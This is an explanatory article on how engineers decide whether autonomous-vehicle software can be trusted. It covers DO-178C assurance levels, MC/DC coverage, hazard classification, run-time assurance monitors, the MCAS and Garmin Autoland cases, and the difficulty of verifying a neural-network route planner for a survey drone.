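# Trusted and Untrusted Software in Autonomous Vehicles: What Can Be Verified Before Deployment, and What May Run When It Cannot

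## What makes software trusted or untrusted

Software controls a growing share of what vehicles do, including keeping airliners on course, braking cars before a collision and, in some drones and road vehicles, choosing the route. Engineers call software safety-critical when a fault in it could injure or kill someone, and regulators generally expect its developer to show that it works before anyone depends on it. Established methods can show this for conventional code, but they leave large gaps for some newer software, especially learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience (a neural network, for instance). Engineers call software untrusted when such gaps remain. Someone must still decide whether it may control a vehicle, and under what conditions.

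### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that software meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones for the real use.

An office ceiling light might be required to switch off after ten minutes without movement. A tester leaves the room, times the light, and finds that it goes out at ten minutes every time, so the software passes verification. Then someone sits still at a desk to read a contract, and the light goes out after ten minutes. The code has no bug, but whoever wrote the requirement assumed that no movement meant nobody was there. Watching people use the office for a day would have exposed this mistake, while further tests against the same requirement never would have.

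In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, written for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) also separate the specification from the implementation. They ask for a valid specification that developers can build, and for an implementation that engineers can verify against it.

### Assurance before use and during use

Design-time assurance is confidence that developers build before deployment, through requirements, reviews, analysis, tests and proofs. DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, takes this approach. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, developers link every line of code to a specific requirement and test every requirement, because testing can't add quality to a finished product.

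Run-time assurance keeps a system safe while it operates. A trusted monitor detects when the system is approaching a breach of a safety limit. At a set trigger threshold, it transfers control to a recovery function, also trusted software, which keeps the vehicle safe, often with reduced performance. Such a system on US Air Force F-16s predicts escape paths over a digital terrain map, takes control from the pilot when impact with the ground is imminent, and returns it once the aircraft will clear the terrain. Brat and Pai call this assurance only when observation triggers some response, such as a recovery or a shutdown; they call observation alone monitoring.

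Run-time assurance still depends on design-time evidence for the monitor and the recovery function. Without that evidence, there is no reason to prefer them to the software they replace.

### Evidence measured against harm

Software is trusted, or assured, when its developers have gathered enough evidence before its use to justify relying on it, given the harm its failure could cause; otherwise it is untrusted.

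Consider a program that suggests routes to the pilot of a small aircraft. The pilot reads the suggestion off a tablet, compares it with the chart and ignores it if it crosses a ridge. A bad suggestion costs a minute, and two hundred flights of sensible ones might be ample evidence for that use. Now connect the program to the autopilot. Not one line of code has changed and the two hundred flights are still on record, but a bad route can now fly the aircraft into the ridge, and two hundred flights are far too few to rule that out. The program is trusted to advise and untrusted to steer. (Advice stops being cheap when the pilot has no time to check it, or has stopped bothering to, so the label "advisory" settles little by itself.)

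A program can lose its trusted status without changing, because trust depends on the evidence available to the person who must approve it. The program has a definite reliability in a given set of conditions, but nobody knows the figure. The approver may therefore distrust excellent software or trust software that soon fails.

Aviation regulators account for potential harm by giving each piece of software an assurance level, which is the rigour they require given the worst result its failure could have. According to DASA, the Australian defence aviation authority, software at a higher level must meet more objectives, and meeting them gives more confidence in the software.

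ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269) has the most explicit wording. In the 2021 edition, a thing is "assured" when "sufficient evidence exists to demonstrate that an acceptable level of rigor has been met". Anything else is "unassured", and the protective software may not use or trust it directly. The unassured function that run-time assurance is there to bound is called a "complex function", though it need not be complex in the ordinary sense. One of ASTM's examples is mature automotive software with a long service history, which is unassured in an aircraft because nobody can show that its makers followed aviation practice. In ASTM's account of ground collision avoidance, the unassured function is the human pilot, because a licence is a form of pedigree that does not cover every way a person can fail.

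ASTM's wording concerns rigour, which is evidence of how people built the software and only indirectly of how often it fails. Evidence can also be missing simply because of cost. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on it, lists cost alongside mathematical complexity and nondeterminism as reasons why guarantees are unavailable.

Brat and Pai write of "less trusted or untrusted functions", which allows for degrees of trust. Their protective software must itself be trusted, meaning that it is fit for its intended purpose and introduces no hazards of its own. ASTM offers run-time assurance as an alternative or complement to design-time assurance, but Brat and Pai hold that the function it bounds must still be assured. They have a point, because ASTM also warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function,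 and it is hard to see how anyone would know the function was poor without doing some assurance work on it.

### Two other meanings of "trusted"

Computer security specialists use "trusted" in almost the opposite sense. For them, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the system's security, whether or not the component is trustworthy. If an unchecked route planner controls a drone's motors directly, a security engineer may call the planner trusted because everything depends on it, which is the same reason it alarms a safety engineer.

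Both usages matter when one program can damage another. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes a small verified program, an enforcer, that intercepts unsafe commands from an unverified controller. The enforcer must also be protected, because a bug or an attack in the controller could overwrite its memory or delay it until its correct command arrives too late to prevent a crash. De Niz summarises the two requirements as "Trusted = Verified & Protected". Evidence that a program can be trusted must therefore cover how other software on the same system could interfere with it.

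Trust can also mean the user's confidence in the system. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on autonomy policy, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that some trust comes only from seeing things work as intended. That is probably true of people, and it matters commercially. But confidence can change a lot on very little evidence, and one well-publicised success can make a system seem proven. Confidence can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. ASTM warned in the 2017 edition of its standard that false alarms undermine users' confidence, though a system that gives false alarms may still prevent every accident.

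### Autonomous, complex, nondeterministic, learned

That 2017 edition defined a complex function as one that can make an aircraft hard to predict, and noted that people sometimes call such software "autonomous", "non-deterministic", "adaptive" or "intelligent". In 2021, ASTM dropped the list and asked instead whether the function had been through accepted assurance practice. This was an improvement because software can have one of the listed properties without the others.

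Autonomous software acts without a person directing each step. Complex software has so many interacting parts that cause and effect become hard to follow. Nondeterministic software can produce different outputs from the same inputs and starting state, which can happen when several processor cores finish their work in a different order each time. A learned component gets its behaviour from training.

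| Software | Autonomous | Complex | Nondeterministic | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timer that turns off an office light | Yes | No | No | No |
| Garmin Autoland, which lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-core route search that shows its result to a pilot | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural network with fixed weights that labels photographs for an analyst | No | Yes | No | Yes |

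A neural network whose numerical weights stay fixed after training performs ordinary arithmetic, and on the same computer it will normally give the same answer for the same image. De Niz distinguishes these trained networks from evolving ones, which keep learning in use, so nobody can know at design time what they will later compute.

Each property affects trust differently. Autonomy mostly increases the harm a mistake can cause, since no person is ready to catch it, so more evidence is needed. Complexity multiplies the cases to check. Nondeterminism makes a passed test weaker evidence about the next run. A trained component lacks the hand-written rules that a reviewer would trace to requirements, so regulators and developers are working on learning assurance, which means planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. These checks are meant to do for learned components what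 design-time assurance does for written code.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland shows that autonomy alone does not make software untrusted. A passenger can activate it by pressing a guarded button, or it activates itself when the pilot stops answering prompts. Autoland then selects an airport, flies a GPS approach, flares, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600. *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (AIN, 2026) describes the M600 as the first aircraft of any kind approved to land itself if the pilot became incapacitated. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft carried the system, across more than 15 models.

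Engineers wrote Garmin Autoland's logic by hand. It chooses an airport using decision trees and weighting algorithms, as the developers explained in Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*. The software weights fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and other factors, then ranks the airports within reach. Each aircraft's manufacturer decides the weights, according to Twin & Turbine; for the M600, Piper asked for 5,000 feet of runway and would accept 4,500 if there was no other choice. An engineer can therefore work out why the system picked one airport over another. It would be much harder to trace the reasons for the output of the landing guidance that Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues studied for the FAA, because that guidance relies on cameras and neural networks.

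Garmin's engineers practised landings on virtual runways 5,000 feet above Kansas before using a real one in February 2016, and by spring 2019 they had flown the M600 about 800 times. As part of validation, test pilots reviewed the airports the software selected, and the team was satisfied when the pilots said they would have chosen the same ones. On a demonstration flight for Twin & Turbine, the aircraft touched down exactly on its GPS target but slightly left of the painted centreline, because the two do not quite coincide. The software had met its requirement, but the requirement did not exactly match the runway. The difference was harmless in this case.

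None of this would have earned approval for everyday landings. Airliner autoland systems need duplicate or triplicate autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and the target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin argued for lower requirements because its safety case assumed that the crew was already incapacitated and the aircraft would probably crash without the system. US and European regulators broadly accepted the argument. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, would not tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed, or the software's assurance level. Outsiders know that the regulators found the evidence sufficient, but not how much evidence there was. Autoland is trusted for an emergency with no working pilot, and the flight manual text for one model, the King Air B200, prohibits its use in normal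 operations. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for routine landings, is aiming for the full autoland standards.

The first real emergency did not fit the assumption, because both pilots were fully conscious. On 20 December 2025 a King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots, who had put on oxygen masks, left the system on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. During the flight one of them reported being able to transmit only on the emergency frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, warns of other limits that matter to a supervising pilot. The system does not detect other aircraft, will not abandon a landing if something blocks the runway, and in some older versions may choose an airport with a closed runway. These limits may be tolerable for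 passengers with no pilot, but they are a validation problem when two capable pilots are aboard. Straub has said that Garmin is learning from the event.

### The survey drone

Suppose a survey company flies a 25 kg drone with several rotors over a quarry and the fields around it, with a public road along one side. The drone cruises at 15 metres per second, 100 metres up. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from that height would release about 25 kilojoules, which is roughly the energy of a small car at 23 km/h and easily enough to kill someone.

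Two programs guide the drone. The autopilot is hand-written code that keeps the aircraft stable, flies it to each waypoint it receives, and can hold position, return home or land. Its manufacturer has requirements, review records and test results for it, which we assume are sufficient for those tasks. The route planner is a neural network trained on maps, wind data and past surveys. Every second, it computes the next waypoint from the drone's position, battery charge and wind estimate. Its weights stay fixed in flight, so it is deterministic even though it is learned and complex. Its surveys cover more ground per battery than the ones the company's staff plan.

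The company has also written down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work: daylight, no rain, wind below 10 metres per second, and no flight over the road. The planner has completed 300 hours of trial flights in these conditions without an incident. But nobody can identify the part of the network that keeps the route away from the road, and the autopilot will fly to any waypoint it is given, including one on the far side of the road.

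If an operator approves each route before take-off, the planner's routes are only suggestions. The company would rather let the planner change the route during flight as the wind changes, with no one approving each waypoint. The company's safety engineer has to decide whether the planner may send unapproved waypoints to the autopilot on a commercial flight and, if so, over which areas and with what trusted software between the two.

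## Setting how much evidence the software needs

The safety engineer cannot tell whether 300 hours of trial flights are enough without first knowing how much harm the planner could do. Airliner developers assess potential harm with a functional hazard assessment, listing the ways each function could fail and rating the worst result of each failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US guidance for airliner systems, puts this step early in a project. Developers can begin before any code exists, because they only need to know what the function is for.

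### Listing the failures

A function can fail by stopping, or by continuing to run and doing the wrong thing. If the company keeps people out of the survey area and uses the FAA's severity classes, a first list of failures for the drone's planner might look like this.

| Planner failure | Worst result | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a longer route than necessary | The survey takes longer | No safety effect |
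| Stops sending waypoints | The autopilot holds position, then returns home | Minor |
| Sends a route that uses too much battery | The drone makes a forced landing inside the permitted area | Major |
| Sends a waypoint outside the permitted area | The drone flies over the road, where a fall could kill someone | Hazardous |

A planner that stops running causes little trouble here. A planner that seems to be working but sends bad waypoints is dangerous, because the autopilot cannot distinguish them from good ones.

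The second row assumes that everything else on the drone works. The FAA warns that failures that are minor on their own can be hazardous or worse together. If the planner stops while a faulty gauge shows a full battery, the drone may hold position until the battery runs out and it falls. Developers therefore have to examine combinations of failures as well as single ones, but they can only list those they think of.

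### Severity classes and failure rates

The FAA limits how often a failure in each class may happen, as an average per flight hour over the life of all aircraft of the type. DO-178C's assurance levels run from A to E. The table shows the usual match between classes and levels when nothing else guards against the software's failure. An objective is one thing the developer must show, and some objectives require a check by someone other than the person who did the work.

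| Class | Worst result | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
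| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking the total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

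1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The tenth and the hundred were rough guesses. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The agency also tells developers that the figure is not an accident target, and that meeting it by calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The second condition is that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic one. Designers usually meet both conditions with backups. Suppose a part fails once in a million hours, and its backup is out of action, unnoticed, for one hour in every thousand. If the two fail independently, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours.

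Much of that result depends on how long the failed backup goes unnoticed. A safety monitor that silently stops working is a hidden failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the guidance, tightened the limits on such failures from September 2024, because under the old rules the agency could certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure and one more failure could cause a catastrophe.

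### Why software gets a level instead of a rate

Failure rates can be multiplied when parts fail independently, as two pumps do when they wear out at different times. But two computers running the same program have the same bugs, so an input that triggers a bug in one will usually trigger it in the other at the same moment. A second copy of the drone's planner would therefore add almost no protection against a bad waypoint.

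Unlike a pump, a bug also has no failure rate of its own. It causes a failure whenever its trigger occurs, so the rate depends on how often the trigger occurs in service, which nobody knows for a bug they have not found. DO-178C leaves out methods for predicting software reliability because their results were not considered trustworthy.

Engineers therefore apply the rate to the failure of the whole system, such as losing control of the rudder. They calculate how much the hardware contributes, and judge the software by how thoroughly its developers looked for mistakes. The FAA calls the second method development assurance. Its guidance still accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but developers of a complex one may be unable to list all its possible states or run all the tests required.

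The weak point in this arrangement is that no calculation links meeting the 71 objectives to a rate of one failure in a billion hours. A company that meets them all has shown that it worked carefully, and regulators accept that in place of proof of the failure rate, which nobody can provide. The good safety record of airliners gives regulators some reason to accept it, but that record comes mostly from hand-written code doing well-understood jobs, so it is much weaker evidence that the same objectives would be enough for a new kind of software.

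### What DO-178C requires

Developers following DO-178C write requirements in two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code. The drone's autopilot might have a high-level requirement to return home if it is airborne and either the battery is low or the radio link is lost. The low-level requirements would define what charge counts as low and how many seconds of silence count as a lost link.

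The links between requirements, code and tests must work in both directions. An engineer can start from the battery requirement and find the code that implements it and the test that checks it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. If no requirement explains the line, the developers have to remove it or justify it, because it may be a leftover test command that switches off a safety check.

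Developers derive tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, explains why they should not derive tests from the code. A tester who does so tends to treat whatever the code does as correct, and will never notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

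Once the requirements-based tests exist, the developers measure how much of the code those tests ran, which engineers call structural coverage. Code that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for. The amount of coverage depends on the level:

- At level C, the tests must run every statement.
- At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.
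- At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. This is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

Level D has no structural coverage objective, and its tests need only cover the high-level requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues were writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, but these coverage rules are the same in DO-178C. Levels A and B look almost identical by number of objectives, yet one of the two that separate them is MC/DC, which can take a great deal of work. (The other is checking any machine code that the compiler added and that engineers cannot trace to the source code.)

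### A coverage example

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page in the agency's software handbook, uses a requirement of the form "A and (B or C)". The autopilot's return-home rule has the same form, where A means that the drone is airborne, B that the battery is low and C that the link is lost. Each condition is true or false, so there are eight combinations, but MC/DC requires tests of only four.

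| Test | A: airborne | B: battery low | C: link lost | Return home? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A affects the result by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Level B would require only tests 1 and 2. These make the decision true once and false once, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the radio link.

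A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests, so the saving is small for three conditions but grows quickly with n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in level A software from five airborne units in 1995, about four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

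Full MC/DC can still miss a bug. If the programmer mistakenly wrote "either B or C, but not both", all four tests would pass and the coverage report would show 100%, but a drone with a low battery and a lost link would not return home. A tester working from the requirement might well add that case, which is a good reason to treat coverage as a check on the tests and never as the goal. Conditions like "battery low" also depend on a numeric limit, and NASA recommends testing just below it, at it and just above it.

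### How military and road-vehicle standards differ

US military programmes use the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. According to a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, engineers should consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, because they cannot estimate software reliability as they do for hardware.

The standard sorts software into five categories of control. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can intervene. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. The third category covers software whose commands pass through redundant protections. Influential software only gives safety-related information to a person who decides, and software in the last category has no effect on safety. A table combines the category with the severity of the harm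 to give an index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

The program that suggests routes to a pilot could kill someone if it failed in the worst way, and as influential software it gets an index of 3. If someone connects it to the autopilot with no safeguard in between, it becomes autonomous software with an index of 1, and the developers must analyse its design and code as well as its requirements and architecture. An aviation assessor would probably reach a similar answer by deciding that the pilot's check makes the failure less severe, but the military method makes that reasoning easier to see. The military method also counts a single death as catastrophic, whereas the FAA's catastrophic class starts at two deaths.

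The 2012 edition is still in use with one amendment. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a US defence department presentation, DeLuca and Vega (2024) dated the amendment to September 2023 and linked it to work on reducing civilian harm. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that revision F would follow if the department approved it. A U.S. Air Force (2026) safety document from May still refers to the amended edition E.

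Carmakers use ISO 26262 to rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (C1 to C3). Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unwanted full steering at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D. If a driver could normally cope, the third number would fall to 2 and the level to C, but that reduction is not available for a vehicle with no driver. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) applies the standard's second edition, from 2018, to military systems.

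### How Boeing underrated MCAS

Each of these methods depends on someone rating the hazard correctly. Boeing rated one too low on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor showed too high an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after false readings again triggered MCAS, killing 157.

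Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". According to a 2019 safety recommendation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor's bad readings also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to find the cause of the nose-down movement while dealing with these warnings.

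Boeing had an early warning in a 2012 simulator session, when a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but left the rating at major.

The rating affected the design. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had accepted a single sensor because of wrong assumptions about the crew and an incomplete review of the cockpit effects. A hazardous rating would have required a detailed safety analysis of the failure, and a catastrophic rating would have ruled out any design in which one bad sensor could cause that failure.

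A higher software level alone would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS behaved as its requirements specified, so more tests against those requirements would have confirmed the same behaviour. Boeing made its mistake in validating those requirements, before the software objectives could help.

The FAA's 2024 guidance reflects a law that Congress passed after the crashes. Developers must now check that crews will recognise a warning and can act in time, and must consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. But the FAA does not think anyone can yet put reliable numbers on crew error. It lets developers assume a correct response if the failure is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, so much still depends on judgement.

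The survey company could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a watching operator will take over. If the drone turns towards the boundary from 60 metres away at 15 metres per second, the operator has four seconds to notice, understand and act.

### The drone's target

The engineer does not count on the operator to intervene and rates leaving the permitted area as hazardous, which sets a limit of one event in 10 million flight hours. The autopilot flies to any waypoint it receives, so if nothing else protects the boundary, every waypoint outside it counts as an event. The planner must then send such a waypoint at most once in 10 million hours. GPS errors, autopilot faults and gusts can also carry the drone out, so the planner's limit must be stricter. If the company reserves half the allowance for those causes, the planner's limit is one in 20 million hours.

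The allowance is better expressed per hour than per waypoint. The planner sends a waypoint every second, or 3,600 an hour, but these are not really separate chances to fail. The drone's position and the wind change little from one second to the next, and a planner that makes a mistake may repeat it for a minute. If the waypoints were separate chances, the full allowance would permit one bad waypoint in 36 billion. A company flying 20 drones for 1,000 hours a year each would take 500 years to reach 10 million hours. The planner has flown 300 hours, far too few for testing to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10 million hours.

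A hazardous rating also puts the planner at level B. The company would have to meet 69 objectives, 18 of them with an independent check, and link the planner's code to low-level requirements, which nobody wrote for a trained network.

The company might object that most escapes would end in an empty field, and it could be right. The FAA lets developers take into account how likely some outside conditions are, provided they have sound data and the condition is independent of the failure. The company would therefore need traffic counts for the road and evidence that the planner is no more likely to fail near the road than elsewhere. That evidence is hard to get for a planner whose errors nobody can predict.

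The rating could also go up. If the drone might hit a car and kill the two people inside, the failure is catastrophic under the FAA's definition, and no single failure may be able to cause it. No amount of evidence about the planner alone could meet that condition, so something independent of the planner would have to keep the drone inside the boundary.

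## Checking whether the software can be fully verified

Some of the 69 objectives for level B were designed for software that a person wrote line by line. Before anyone pays for work on the other objectives, the safety engineer should find out which ones the planner cannot meet. The engineer can find most of the obstacles by asking six questions, which apply to any component, learned or not.

Software is fully verified, for the engineer's purposes, when its developers have met every DO-178C objective for its level and the evidence serves the purpose of each objective. DO-178C does not require testing every possible input, even at level A, where four tests were enough for a decision with eight combinations. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) is right that nobody could test every possible state of software that adapts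 or has a nearly infinite number of states, but its claim that current methods require such testing is not true of DO-178C.

### Can anyone write the requirement completely?

Suppose a camera system must "detect any aircraft in this image". A developer has to decide whether this includes an airliner four pixels wide, a wingtip behind a hangar, a paraglider, or the reflection of an aircraft in a puddle. A committee could settle these cases, but the low-level requirements are harder to write. There, the autopilot's "battery low" becomes a charge below a stated limit. Nobody can write the equivalent for "aircraft", because nobody knows a rule about pixel brightness that picks out aircraft and nothing else. A developer who knew such a rule could program it directly instead of using a neural network.

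Developers supply examples instead. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann et al., 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs from a camera on the aircraft, and it treats the system's image sets as requirements. The written rules for the data call for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. The rules require images in each category but not for every combination, and one of the datasets has 552 images, so it can cover fewer than half of the combinations. If no image shows a foggy dawn in San Diego, there is no requirement for what the network should do in that case.

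Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, make this worse. Some developers now use them in vehicles to interpret scenes or plan. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can completely specify such a system's behaviour at the level of the model. They want engineers to specify and check the parts around the model.

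But some learned components do have complete requirements. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce two collision-avoidance tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The tables already give the correct advice for every listed combination of range, angle and other inputs, so the whole requirement is to match the table. The networks are there to save memory. Even a heavily reduced table for the full-scale horizontal system takes more than 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. (Someone must still validate the table.)

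### Can engineers trace each part to a requirement?

The code that runs a trained network is short and simple. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by stored weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. An engineer can trace every line to a requirement to evaluate the network. But the network's behaviour comes from the weights. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to link individual weights to functions the network performs, because an algorithm set the weights and people cannot interpret them.

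Tracing would expose a leftover test command in the autopilot because the command has its own lines of code. But if the planner had learned to head for the road whenever the wind blew from the west at 7 metres per second, that behaviour would be spread across thousands of weights that also produce useful behaviour.

Coverage measurements do not help either. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel cite a case in which one randomly chosen input ran all of a network's code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. If the company replaced the planner's trained weights with random numbers, the same single test would still reach 100% coverage.

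Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel suggest partly getting round this by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Engineers can then trace the code to the network and check that both give the same outputs. The link from the network up to the written requirement is still missing, but level D does not require developers to show it, and they conclude that a low-criticality network can meet every level D objective. They rejected classifying the weights as a configuration file because DO-178C would then require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is the original problem.

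### Can testers group the inputs?

Suppose the autopilot treats any battery charge below 30% as low. Every charge of 30% or more takes the same path through the code, so a tester can try a few of these values, mostly near the limit, and expect the same behavior from the software for the rest. Nearly all practical testing depends on such groups of values, called equivalence classes.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible values, or about 10^24,082. That size alone would not matter if testers knew which images the network treats alike, but they do not, and how similar two images look to a person is a poor guide. A network adds up thousands of small contributions. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by one brightness level, and every change pushes the sum in the same direction, the total may be enough to change the answer, although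 a person sees no difference. A correct answer on one photograph is therefore only weak evidence about nearly identical ones. How far a large number of tests can make up for this is a statistical question.

When a component has only a few inputs, developers can sometimes skip the grouping and check every point on a grid of inputs. Christensen and colleagues compared each of their collision-avoidance networks with its specification table at every grid point, and the better designs agreed on at least 97% of the entries. A small lookup table supplies the correct answers for the rest, so the combined system matches the specification at every grid point. The check does not cover inputs between those points. An earlier study of a similar system proved agreement across continuous blocks of inputs, but only at one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The systems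 Christensen and colleagues tested were also simplified, and the full ones may have 10,000 times as many states.

The drone's planner could go through the same kind of check. At its cruising height it takes five numbers, namely two for position and one each for battery charge, wind speed and wind direction. If the permitted area is about a kilometre across, a grid with steps of 1 metre, 1% of charge, 1 metre per second of wind and 10 degrees of direction has

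1,000 × 1,000 × 100 × 10 × 36 = 36 billion points.

A computer that evaluates the network a million times a second would finish in ten hours. It could report every point from which the planner sends a waypoint outside the permitted area, but not whether the routes are good. The drone might also cross the road between two permitted waypoints if the boundary bends inwards.

### Will the same inputs give the same result?

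Engineers call software nondeterministic for several unrelated reasons, and developers can remove most of them.

| Source | What happens | Can developers remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | A planner that tries random routes settles on a different one each time | Yes, by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence |
| Thread timing | Parts of a program that run at once reach shared data in a different order | Yes, by fixing the schedule or making the order irrelevant |
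| Floating-point order | Parallel processors add the same numbers in a different order and round differently | Yes, by fixing the order, usually with some loss of speed |
| Time limits | A planner returns the best route found so far, and a busy processor has found fewer | Yes, by limiting the number of steps |
| Surroundings | Wind, light and sensor noise differ on every flight | No |

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the numbers, because the computer rounds after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.004 again, so the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real computers keep many more figures, and the difference rarely matters,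 except when a network scores "turn left" and "turn right" almost equally.

Some of these remedies require further work. A company that fixes a random seed must use the same seed in operation as in testing. A planner with a limit of 10,000 steps gives repeatable routes only if the developers can show that 10,000 steps always fit in the available time. Variation in thread timing is often less serious than it sounds. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, points out that the exact timing of each calculation may vary a lot without harm, provided the whole computation finishes before its deadline and the design allows for the variation.

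The table includes surroundings because people often blame them for nondeterminism, but strictly they are not a source of it. If the wind changes, the program's inputs change, and even the simplest program may respond differently to different inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues found the terminology so awkward that, after defining "deterministic", they avoided the word for the rest of their report.

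A network with fixed weights has none of the first four problems if its developers control the order of arithmetic. Some engineers conclude that critics exaggerate the problem of nondeterminism. Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that the outputs of such networks are "neither random nor unpredictable". This is useful in practice because an engineer can replay a failure exactly, and an input that passes a test once will pass it again.

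Repeatability does not make the planner verifiable, however. Running it a thousand times on one input produces the same waypoint each time, but doesn't show what it will do on a different input. Dmitriev et al. found no way to trace weights or usefully measure coverage even in fixed networks. Software can also be verifiable without being repeatable. If an autopilot picked at random from five emergency landing sites that engineers had already checked, nobody could predict its choice, but the engineers could verify every possible outcome in an afternoon.

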